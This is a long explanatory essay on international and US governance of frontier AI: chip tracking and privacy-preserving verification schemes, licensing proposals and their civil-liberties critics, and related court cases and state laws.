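One reader asked Hanson what he thought of AI 2040, a plan the reader remembered as relying on relatively light chip tracking. SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* says the plan was published by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. The group released it in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a forecast. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* notes the plan's modest subtitle, "The least bad plan we currently know of."

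*AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) describes a joint American and Chinese regime that would track 98.5 percent of chips and audit the sites that house them. The AI Futures Project's earlier outline of such a plan listed an international chip registry and control mechanisms built into the chips among the possible tools. These tools are much the same as MIRI's.

The reader was right in another sense, because AI 2040 would let developers do far more than MIRI's draft, which would ban even a new model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1. Under AI 2040, developers would expand AI rapidly in the early 2030s, pause in the middle of the decade once their models matched human geniuses so that researchers could work on making AI safe, and then deploy millions of such systems.

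The plans' different purposes affect how much cheating each can tolerate. If the world had a million H100s, tracking 98.5 percent of them would leave 15,000 unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues calculate that those could complete a forbidden run of 10^24 FLOP in less than a day. During a halt, a secret project of that size might become the most advanced in the world. Under AI 2040, it would presumably trail the legal projects, at least until they paused.

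AI 2040 assumes it will take about ten years before people can assemble dangerous amounts of computing power that no one can track. If researchers finish the safety work by then, governments never have to monitor home computers. MIRI's researchers doubt that anyone can promise the work will be finished in time, so they would restrict research to keep chip tracking useful for longer. AI 2040 therefore carries less risk of a permanent enforcement apparatus, but more risk that untrackable computing power arrives before the safety problem is solved.

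A plan that allowed genius-level models could become more intrusive than MIRI's. Scher and colleagues want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control who runs it as well as who trains the next one. A stolen copy would need far fewer chips to run than it took to train, so governments would have a strong reason to watch much smaller computers than those MIRI proposes to inspect.

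## Can AI chips be checked without exposing private data?

In principle, AI chips can be checked without exposing private data. Researchers have worked out in some detail how an inspector could check for a forbidden training run without seeing the developer's model, training data or code. By late 2026 they had tested parts of this on single chips and small models, but had published no test of a complete system at a large data center. Even a perfect system would answer only part of the charge that enforcement means mass surveillance. It would stop inspectors from reading private data, but someone would still have to write the rules and look for undeclared chips.

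These methods are called privacy-preserving verification, and they matter to governments and companies at least as much as to the public. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states have long cared whether arms inspections leak military secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets. With AI the danger is unusually direct, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A Chinese inspector who left a Texas data center with a copy would have spread the technology the treaty restricts.

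### Shavit's fingerprints

Much of the later work builds on a scheme that the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a language model. The scheme relies on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from files. Anyone who later receives a file can recalculate its hash and see whether it matches, but nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

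The scheme has six steps:

1. Governments follow advanced chips from the factory and keep a directory of who owns each one.
2. At random moments, software built into a chip pauses it briefly and copies the model weights in its memory. The owner stores the copy. The inspector will later see only a hash of it, which serves as a fingerprint.
3. The developer keeps a record of every training run, with the settings, the training data in order, and copies of the weights at intervals. The inspector gets a hash of the record, so the developer can't rewrite it afterwards.
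4. The inspector picks some of the developer's chips at random, confirms their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the fingerprints.
5. For each fingerprint, the developer supplies the training record that led to those weights. The two sides test the record on a small group of computers that both of them trust and that has no connection to the outside world.
6. If the record passes, a program on the same computers checks whether the run broke a rule, and the inspector learns the answer.

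In the fifth step, repeating the whole training run would cost as much as the original. Instead, the inspector chooses a few pairs of saved weights, *W*ᵢ and *W*ᵢ₊ₖ, that lie *k* training steps apart. The trusted computers start from the first, repeat the *k* steps with the recorded data and arrive at their own version, *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ. The record passes if

‖*W*ᵢ₊ₖ − *W*′ᵢ₊ₖ‖ < ε,

where ε is a small allowance for the random errors that chips make.

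Checking the training record is also the least secure step. A chip's share of the weights contains millions or billions of numbers, and Shavit thought it plausible that a developer could not fake a training record that ended in exactly those numbers. But he could not prove it, and other researchers had already defeated earlier tests of this type. Three years later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classed proofs of training as needing research and development.

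Shavit limited the scheme to specialised data-center chips. He acknowledged that people could misuse small models, or run a stolen large one, on ordinary hardware, but wrote that policing personal computers "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds". The scheme also could not cover hundreds of thousands of data-center chips already sold in 2023, because many lacked the necessary security features and governments might never find them.

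### How many chips would an inspector need to check?

Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for 30 days to continue a training run past the legal limit. Each chip logs a fingerprint at random times, once every ten days on average. The probability that a chip logs at least one during those 30 days is 1 − e⁻³, or about 95 percent. Since one chip in ten took part, a randomly chosen chip has about a 9.5 percent chance of carrying evidence of the run.

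For the inspector to find evidence with probability *p*, Shavit's formula gives the number of chips to inspect, *s*, as

*s* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − 0.095).

The inspector needs to check 24 chips for a 90 percent chance and 47 for a 99 percent chance. The developer can't know in advance which chips the inspector will check.

The number of chips an inspector must check depends on the share that are hidden. If a developer hid 1,000 chips among 100,000, the inspector would need to check about 240. A thousand H100s can do around 10^24 FLOP in a month, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow for a whole training run. Catching a violation of that size therefore takes more work in the largest fleets, but it is well within a government's ability.

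Shavit assumed a worldwide total of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would need to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching any run of 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. He guessed that one inspector could check a thousand a year, so the work would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

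On the same assumptions, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors, still a small agency. But if governments kept lowering the limit to match the older trend in algorithmic progress, the number of inspectors would grow tenfold about every two years. After six years it would pass two million, and they would be checking far smaller machines than Shavit had in mind.

### What researchers have tested

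The simplest of the later methods reveals only roughly where a chip is. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,500 kilometers away. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a rudimentary version already works on H100s, Nvidia is developing its own, and lawmakers are considering the method as a way to catch smugglers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates its precision as relatively low. The method can show that a chip sold to a company in Singapore is not in Shanghai, but it doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

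Manufacturers can also restrict chips without collecting any information about them. When thousands of chips train one model, they constantly exchange data, and an H100 can do this about 14 times as fast as a high-end gaming card. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explains that a cap on this speed would keep a buyer from joining chips into a cluster large enough for frontier training. After the American export controls of 2022, Nvidia sold Chinese buyers a version of the H100 with slower links, and DeepSeek trained a leading model on about 2,000 of them. A cap strict enough to prevent such training would presumably also hamper much lawful work.

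Other researchers try to recognise training by the electricity a chip uses. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded the current for 23.4 hours while the chip stood idle, answered prompts or trained a small language model. He built his detector using only recordings of permitted work and set it to raise an alarm when the current stopped resembling that work. It caught all 188 periods of training he had hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

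This method is about as private as a check of the chip's work can be, since the inspector never touches the data. But Kimpson tested it only on a model thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and not against an operator who adapted to the detector. The method also fails, sometimes without warning, if the inspector's original recording of permitted work is incomplete or dishonest. Two earlier studies he summarises distinguished training from other work with 97 and 98 percent accuracy, but were much less accurate against some kinds of disguise.

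False alarms could also be a nuisance at scale. At one per chip every 8.8 hours, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 a day, though that rate is uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Large training runs use many chips at once, so inspectors might be able to safely ignore an alarm from only one chip. Kimpson's test used a single chip, so it could not show whether this would work.

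There has been some progress on training records. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working program that signs and hashes the record of a training run so an outsider can detect later changes. It handles only small models for tables and images. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system closer to Shavit's fifth step, meant for customers who pay another company to adapt a model. The customer picks a stretch of the training, and a secure part of a processor repeats it and compares the results.

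Secure processors of this kind are already sold under the name Confidential Computing. Two parties can each submit encrypted data, agree on a program and receive its output without seeing each other's data. Britain's AI Security Institute has used this technology in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. The pilot is the best evidence that an outsider can test a frontier company's model without taking a copy.

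But hackers keep finding ways past these protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. A treaty would also give the chips to governments with strong reasons to break them and unlimited time to try. Baker and colleagues doubt that current AI chips or the next generation will be secure enough. Many hardware flaws can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

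### Designs that nobody has built

In theory, zero-knowledge proofs could make most of this hardware unnecessary. A developer could use one to prove to an inspector that, for instance, a training run had used less than 10^24 FLOP, without revealing anything else. Neither side would need to trust the other's computers. But producing such a proof for a large training run would take far too much computing, so Shavit proposed using a trusted cluster instead.

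In the trusted cluster that Baker and colleagues describe, the inspector supplies and secures the computers so the developer can't tamper with the tests. The developer controls the outer room, blocks wireless signals and watches everyone who leaves, so the inspector can't take the data. Only a small, agreed amount of information comes out, perhaps just "pass" or "fail".

The inspector must also know that the developer has submitted all its work. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway for this purpose in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. The gateway would hash all data entering or leaving a data center and send the inspector only the hashes, on an optical cable split in two so that the operator could see what the inspector received. Later, the inspector could pick some hashes and have the operator submit the matching data to a trusted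 cluster. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of revealing it. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

Cankaya and colleagues assume a data center that serves a language model to outside customers. The inspector would see nothing private, but the operator would have to store all the data that passed through, including the customers' questions and the model's replies, for as long as the agreement required. Many companies already keep such data for a time, but a treaty could oblige them to keep it for years, and a police force or a hacker might want the archive for reasons unrelated to AI. A power sensor needs no such archive, which is a good reason to prefer it where it works.

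The most ambitious designs would stop a forbidden run instead of reporting it. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose such a system in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a study for ARIA, a British government research agency. A tamper-proof box would hold each AI chip and a small processor that monitored the chip's instructions and data and enforced agreed limits. Outsiders would need to know only that the box was intact and the limits were in force. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider building the processor into new chips or adding it to existing ones. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which is sympathetic to the idea, still calls these devices "conceptual".

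### Six layers of verification, three of them human

Since any one method may fail, Baker and colleagues recommend combining six:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signs
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- spying by national intelligence agencies

Each method could in principle be enough to verify an agreement, and a cheater would have to evade all of them. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a secret project on that scale would involve many people who might talk.

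The three technical layers protect private data best, but Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around them until much more research is done. The human layers need little new technology and could start soonest. If governments agreed on a halt next year, they would therefore begin with informants, interviews and espionage, and might later replace some of these with sensors. They would mostly scrutinize AI employees and their suppliers. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but decline to recommend developing them because they could be abused.

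Undeclared sites are a harder problem. A sensor or a gateway works only in a building whose owner has let inspectors in. Cankaya and colleagues leave hidden computers out of their design. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on chip use involve a known, cooperating owner, and that their value depends on what share of all chips governments monitor. To find the rest, governments would have to trace chips from the factory, study satellite images and follow tips, much as under the MIRI draft, and the cryptography would not make that work more private.

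Baker and colleagues limit their verification proposals to projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. They see the exclusion of smaller projects partly as a protection against government overreach. They think verification would delay a given capability, though not indefinitely, and so allow time to understand new systems and prepare defenses.

### Chips that need permission to run

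Verification becomes more dangerous when the same device can also switch a chip off. Under one scheme, a chip would slow down or stop unless it regularly received a digital license. This would make hidden data centers useless without anyone having to find them, closing the largest gap in the other methods and greatly reducing the need for informants. But whoever issued the licenses could also shut down lawful data centers.

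Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a version of this in his January 2025 essay *d/acc*. The title is short for a philosophy of decentralized and defensive technological progress, so he is an unlikely advocate of central control. He preferred to make people legally liable for the harm their AI caused. If that proved too weak, he wrote, he would want "a global 'soft pause' button on industrial-scale hardware" (quoted by the cryptocurrency news site Bitcoinist). The most powerful AI machines would need weekly signatures from several international bodies, which could withhold them in an emergency to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two.

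Buterin tried to prevent misuse by making each set of signatures valid for every machine. The signing bodies could not shut down one company or country while sparing another, so nobody could use a shutdown to punish a critic. But they would have to stop harmless projects along with dangerous ones, and they might hesitate until it was too late. The pause would also leave much computing power in use. If the world had ten million H100s, a 99 percent cut would leave 100,000. A developer who controlled all of those could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month.

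Under Buterin's rule, a chip needs every signature to keep running, so any one body can stop the world's AI hardware by refusing to sign. Baker and colleagues suggest the opposite safeguard, in which several parties must approve any enforcement action, so any one of them can keep the machines on. People who mainly fear extinction will prefer Buterin's rule, while those who mainly fear abuse of power will prefer Baker's, and no cryptographic protocol can make that choice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has built a prototype of shared control over training runs, and lists how to choose the signatories as an open question.

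Without Buterin's all-or-nothing rule, a government that issued licenses could let a hostile newspaper's or university's licenses lapse. Few dissidents own data-center chips, so it would more often pressure the cloud company that rented chips to them. Governments can already seize computers or cut off the electricity, but they have to send officers and, in most democracies, get a court order. Letting a license lapse would attract less attention, and it could disable a data center on another continent. If the American government controlled the licenses for American-designed chips, every country that bought them would depend on its goodwill.

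Shavit calls his scheme "fundamentally non-coercive" because it requires continuous participation and consent. That fairly describes two governments that inspect each other, since either can refuse and accept the consequences. It is less convincing for a company, which can't withdraw its consent from its own government. Shavit expects regulators to have civil and criminal penalties, and he would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt. How easily a government could misuse the scheme depends on where the fingerprints go. In one version, each chip stores its own fingerprints, and officials who wanted to stop a chip would still have to send someone to the building. In the other, the chip sends each fingerprint to a central server that the inspector trusts. The chip can't resume work until the server confirms receipt, so whoever controlled the server could stop the chip remotely.

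A government could also abuse verification without switching anything off, by changing the rule that inspectors check. Shavit's inspectors could check whether the training data contain code for cyberattacks. With a different program, they could check for banned political writing while still keeping the developer's data confidential. Baker and colleagues describe equipment that could run almost any such test. An inspector may keep the test secret to prevent cheating, and a developer told only that it had failed would struggle to appeal.

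Privacy-preserving methods might make this kind of censorship easier to introduce, since they remove the objection that inspectors would read everyone's data. *How to Catch a GPU*, a 2026 survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, sets aside legal and sovereignty questions and assesses only whether the methods would work. That is reasonable for an engineering paper, but critics of a halt worry more about how a government would use methods that worked. Governments could reduce the danger by choosing devices that measure only the amount of computing, such as power sensors, which can't be used to detect banned books. The flexible devices that Petrie and colleagues propose are attractive because officials could update the rules as algorithms improved, but that would also make these devices the easiest to repurpose.

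## Would licensing AI developers restrict civil liberties?

Licensing would restrict the freedom of companies and researchers to train and publish the most capable AI models. It would barely affect people who only use AI, unless officials refused licenses because of the content a model produces. Americans debating licensing between 2023 and 2025 disagreed about how likely such refusals were and whether publishing a model is a form of speech.

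### What a license would have required

Sam Altman made the idea of licensing AI developers famous in May 2023, when he testified before a Senate subcommittee. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reports that he wanted a new government agency to license the developers of powerful models and revoke the license of any company that ignored safety standards. In the hearing, which Hendrix (2023) published in *Transcript*, Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI with nuclear power, where a federal commission has to license a reactor before anyone can build it. Altman agreed that AI developers should need a license too. When Graham asked about China, Altman said controls needed global effect but this didn't require a world organization.

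Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed. She wanted rules for particular uses of AI, with the strictest for the riskiest uses, and saw no need for a new agency. When Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools might need a license.

Two months later, more than twenty researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wanted developers to register with the government, assess a model's dangerous capabilities before release, let outside experts test it, and monitor it after release. They suggested licensing as one way to enforce this. A government could require a license to release a frontier model or, more strictly, to train one.

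In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea of licensing into a one-page plan. According to the text from Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release, control the quality of its data and report accidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules.

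Hawley and Blumenthal's plan did not define "sophisticated" or "high-risk", so a small company could not have known whether it needed a license. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that Congress would have to define the key terms before anyone could license AI firms. The Center for AI Policy supported the plan, but its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* also asked for specific criteria.

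Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes the senators' bill, which would require developers to submit any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP for government evaluation. A developer who skipped the evaluation would pay $1 million for every day the model was in use, or $365 million a year. That might ruin a start-up, but the largest companies could treat it as a cost of doing business. Altman had meanwhile moved away from supporting such oversight. Fortune described his May 2025 Senate testimony as "worlds away" from his 2023 appearance, since he now praised American innovation and wanted to keep doing what had worked.

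### Power for officials and incumbents

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, answered *Frontier AI Regulation* the same month with an essay, *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. A regulator who demanded such a guarantee for a model would in practice forbid its release. Governments and a few licensed companies would still have the full model, while everyone else got a restricted product or nothing. If AI became as powerful as its developers expected, Howard argued, this would create the kind of concentrated power that free societies had spent centuries undoing. He wanted governments to regulate what people do with AI and leave development alone.

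His argument is strongest against a license that covers many developers. At $2 an hour for each H100 chip, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly $140 million. Few organisations can pay that, with or without a license, so a licensing threshold at that level would mostly regulate companies that are already powerful. A run of 10^24 FLOP would cost about $1.4 million, and with a threshold that low, the paperwork would begin to deter universities and young companies.

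Regulating only uses also has a weakness, because a rule about permitted uses won't deter someone planning a biological attack, and nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them. But Howard was right that people outside the licensed companies would lose the ability to examine or change a model, and could use only the products a company chose to sell them.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had objected on more practical grounds in June 2023. They argued that licensing would not work because the cost of training a model with a given capability was falling fast, so criminals and foreign governments could soon train their own without seeking a license. They also argued that licensing would hurt open research, in which outsiders look for flaws in published models, and would leave more of society dependent on a few models, so a flaw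 in one would affect every product built on it.

Like treaty inspectors, a domestic regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold or let it become obsolete. If the government cannot enforce a licensing requirement against large companies alone, it will be tempted to enforce it against smaller ones too, though Narayanan and Kapoor did not claim that licensing was tyrannical.

### Is publishing a model speech?

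In the United States, the constitutional objection depends on what the license covers. Running thousands of chips for three months to train a model is an industrial activity, and a government can probably license it much the way it licenses chemical plants. Publishing a paper about how to do it is plainly speech. Publishing the model's weights falls between the two.

Opponents of licensing cite *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* more often than any other case. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish its source code, the version people read and write. The government told him he needed an arms exporter's license. He sued, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations,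 so the license was a prior restraint, a government barrier to speech before anyone has heard it. The majority also objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and that applicants had no adequate way to get court review.

*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than those who cite it suggest. The full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, but the government then loosened its rules, and no court issued a final ruling on the point. The panel had also declined to say that all software is speech. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

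Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code. They are billions of numbers that no one wrote and no one can read, though researchers do study them. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft treaty, and the lawyer Alex Mark conclude in *Governing AI R&D* (2025) that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They still class limits on releasing a model openly, or on selling remote access to it, as a form of prior restraint. They also think the amendment probably protects the text a person produces with a chatbot, because the chatbot is a tool. Inserra (2024) makes the broader libertarian case in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*. That case is probably strongest on users' speech. People write letters, essays and political leaflets with these systems, so a government that withdraws one takes away a means of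 expression, even if the weights themselves are not speech.

A prior restraint is not always unlawful. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing law because it lacked safeguards. The state then required its censors to decide quickly and go promptly to court, and it kept licensing films until 1981. The United States could therefore probably license the release of AI models without violating the Constitution, provided that officials applied clear rules and judges could quickly overrule them.

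### The model bill of 2024

The most detailed licensing plan appeared in April 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) presented the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which the Washington advocacy group hoped members of Congress would adopt in whole or in part. None sponsored it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *RTFB*, went through it clause by clause. He is a blogger, usually known as Zvi, who wants firm rules for frontier AI, so he read it sympathetically, though he disliked several clauses. By his account it would have worked as follows:

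- A new federal agency, led by a presidential appointee whom the Senate had confirmed, would sort AI systems into four levels of concern.
- Developers could train low-concern systems freely. At first these would be systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP.
- Above that, developers would register their training plans in advance and test the model every month. If it scored 80 percent on any of several chosen tests, they would have to stop and report it.
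- For a high-concern system, developers would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment.
- The agency would track high-performance AI chips.
- In an AI emergency, the president could suspend permits, seize weights, limit access to hardware or halt the whole field for up to a year, or longer with the consent of Congress.

Three randomly chosen officials would decide each application within 60 days. A rejected developer could appeal to a board and then to the courts. Anyone who trained a model after a refusal, or defied an emergency order, would face 10 to 25 years in prison. Anyone who trained a model without applying would face at most a year, which Zvi thought gave developers an odd incentive not to apply.

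The same lesser offence covered using a frontier model without a permit. A deployment permit would have specified a set of users, so customers of a licensed chatbot would presumably have been safe from prosecution, but someone running a downloaded model at home might not have been.

Panels would have scored applicants on their safety plans and on their "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry them out. A developer could meet every stated requirement and still be refused because officials did not trust it. Zvi, who supports permits, said this could lead to denying Elon Musk a permit or locking out newcomers. Similar discretion troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

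Zvi saw why the drafters wanted officials to consider whether a company is reckless. Without that discretion, he argued, the written rules have to be strict enough to contain the most reckless company, and careful ones suffer too. But officials can also use that discretion to favor their friends. He would have replaced much of the scoring with fixed requirements. That seems better for anyone worried about liberty, even if it means stricter rules, because a company can challenge a fixed requirement in court far more easily than an official's opinion of its character.

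### Chilson's charge and the reply

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation of technology, called the bill the most authoritarian piece of technology legislation he had read in his career. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Chilson made his case at length in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. The Center for AI Policy's director, Green-Lowe (2024), replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the article was "deeply misleading" on three points.

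Chilson wrote that the agency would govern AI systems "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. Zvi thought both were exaggerating. Weather forecasters, like makers of search engines and self-driving cars, would still have had to ask for permission, but they would have qualified for a fast-track form less than two pages long.

Chilson also said that open-source projects would have to identify every user and confirm that each had a legitimate purpose. Green-Lowe called this false, but his only support was that such projects would pay no application fee and regulators would have to treat them fairly. Neither point shows that a project could release a model to strangers. Zvi thought that an open model at the high-concern level would fail five of the eight tests for a deployment permit, and that a regulator who took the tests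 seriously would have to refuse it. Zvi was content with that result, but Chilson's readers would not have been, and Green-Lowe should have admitted it.

Their third dispute was over the agency's own emergency powers, which were in addition to the president's. Chilson wrote that the administrator alone could shut down the frontier AI industry for six months. Green-Lowe said the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved. Even by Green-Lowe's account, the administrator could close the industry for two months without prior approval from a judge or the president.

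Green-Lowe did not dispute the rest of Chilson's list, which included making it a crime to trade even one registered chip without the right form, letting investigators raid premises, letting guards remove people from buildings, and funding an agency through the fines and fees it imposed. A short letter cannot answer everything, but these were the powers that made the charge of authoritarianism plausible. The last is troubling because an agency funded by fines has a motive to impose them.

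Chilson was partly right about checks on the agency. He said the bill exempted it from the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel an agency's rules. Congress could still have canceled them, but the agency could have put urgent rules into force without the usual 60-day wait, and could have brought back a canceled rule after changing one important threshold or consequence by 20 percent. Zvi called the 20 percent clause "shenanigans" and wanted it removed. Another clause made it hard for courts to overturn a rule that tightened the controls. Agencies change their minds in both directions, so rules that are easier to tighten than to loosen will tend to get tighter.

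Zvi asked what critics would want a president to do if an AI were about to cause a catastrophe. He doubted that anyone wanted the president to wait for Congress. One of his readers wondered if the government would fire missiles at the data center and argue about the law afterwards. If so, a statute with time limits might restrain a president more than having no statute would. But a president who already has the legal power to halt an industry may use it on weaker evidence than he would need to order a missile strike.

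Several of the bill's details were therefore authoritarian, but a legislature could have removed most of them and kept licensing. A permit system for large training runs does not need a clause about 20 percent changes or an agency that keeps its own fines. It is less clear whether licensing could work without criminal penalties, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars may ignore anything milder.

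### SB 1047, which had no license

In the same article, Chilson attacked a much weaker bill, California's SB 1047. Introduced in February 2024, it was the first American bill to deal specifically with extreme risks from frontier models, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and others of equal ability. According to LegiPlex's summary, the bill's main requirements for developers were to be able to shut the model down completely and to write a safety plan before training began. The state's attorney general could read the full plan.

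Chilson wrote that a new state office could impose conditions on a research proposal or "block it entirely". The bill gave no office the power to approve proposals. It had developers write their own plans and let the state sue those that broke the law. Legislators dropped the new office from the bill in August 2024.

His point about vagueness was stronger. Forms of the word "reasonable" appeared more than 30 times, and developers might not learn what it meant until they were in court. But courts have long asked whether drivers and doctors behaved reasonably, and few people consider that authoritarian.

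Scott Alexander joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that people on Twitter thought the bill would ban all technology more complicated than a toaster. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security.

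Under the model bill, people could face 25 years in prison and a president could seize their software. The other bill required large companies to write a safety plan and follow it. A critic who calls both authoritarian does little to help voters tell them apart. Zvi complained that libertarian groups "cry wolf" about every proposal, which is unfortunate because some of their objections to the model bill were sound.

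### The right to compute

Some opponents of licensing tried to block it in advance. In April 2025 Montana became the first state with a "right to compute" law, which treats limits on the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources as limits on property and free expression. State and local governments in Montana may impose such a limit only if it is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, which is close to the strictest test American courts apply. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model bills for conservative legislators, turned the law into a template, and legislators in states such as New Hampshire and Ohio proposed their own versions.

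Montana's law protects both a person with a gaming computer and a company with a data center. To register every GPU, the state legislature would have to repeal the law or show that no milder measure would work. But the law names some interests that can justify a limit, including preventing fraud and harmful deepfakes, and a court might well accept preventing a mass-casualty attack as another. The law also requires operators of AI-controlled critical infrastructure to have a risk management plan.

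Montana's law would not block a federal license, because federal laws within Congress's powers and treaties approved by the Senate override state law. Most serious proposals for licensing frontier AI have been federal, and Montana has few frontier developers. The law therefore matters mainly as a political signal and as protection against a state that might one day copy SB 1047 or go beyond it.

### Medicines, aircraft and printing presses

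Advocates reply that free countries routinely license dangerous industries without becoming dictatorships. In the United States, regulators must approve a new medicine before a company can sell it, and they must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers. Nuclear plants also need a license before they operate.

That is enough to refute the claim that licensing is inherently authoritarian. It also fits training runs fairly well, because a large data center is about as easy to find as a factory, and an accident there could hurt people who never agreed to the risk.

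The comparison is weaker when officials have to decide whether a model is safe. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine for a particular disease with patients who did not, and aircraft engineers know what loads a wing must bear. No one has an agreed test that shows a general-purpose AI will not deceive its users or help with a weapon, so officials would have to rely more on judgement, which leaves more room for favoritism. They may also refuse nearly every application. In 2012 the American nuclear regulator approved construction of a new reactor for the first time since 1978, though high costs and weak demand explain much of that gap.

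AI models also differ from medicines and reactors in that they produce language. At the 2023 hearing, Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Free countries license nuclear material, but England let its licensing of printing lapse in 1695, and few people have wanted to restore it. AI models could resemble both, because the same system can help one person write a pamphlet and another design a pathogen.

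Broadcasting may therefore be the most useful comparison. The United States has licensed radio and television stations for about a century and has remained free, but politicians have tried to use the licenses against their critics. In 1972 Richard Nixon, angry about the *Washington Post*'s Watergate coverage, talked privately about making trouble for the paper's owner over its television licenses. Soon afterwards, his allies challenged the licenses of the company's Florida stations. The company kept the licenses, but it had to pay lawyers and its share price fell.

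Since August 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before they offer many chatbots to the public, and its rules require the content to reflect "core socialist values". This is in effect a license, and censorship is one of its stated purposes. An American license that required testing only for help with weapons or cyberattacks would be very different. Congress would have to write the permitted tests into law to keep it that way, because an agency that could choose its own tests might later add political ones.

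### Licensing without a law

By late 2026 Congress had not passed a licensing law, but the federal government had begun to decide when some models could be released to the public. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues had already concluded in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) that a full licensing system would almost certainly need new legislation, but that officials could achieve parts of it with export controls and emergency economic powers.

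President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 seemed to rule out licensing. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government 30 days' access to a frontier model before release. As Spencer Fane's *When the models move faster than the rules* notes, the order disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Users had reportedly found ways around the safeguards on the company's new model, Fable 5, and could get its help with cyberattacks. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) recounts that the department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using the model and gave it 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off access to the most powerful version, including for Americans, although export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners.

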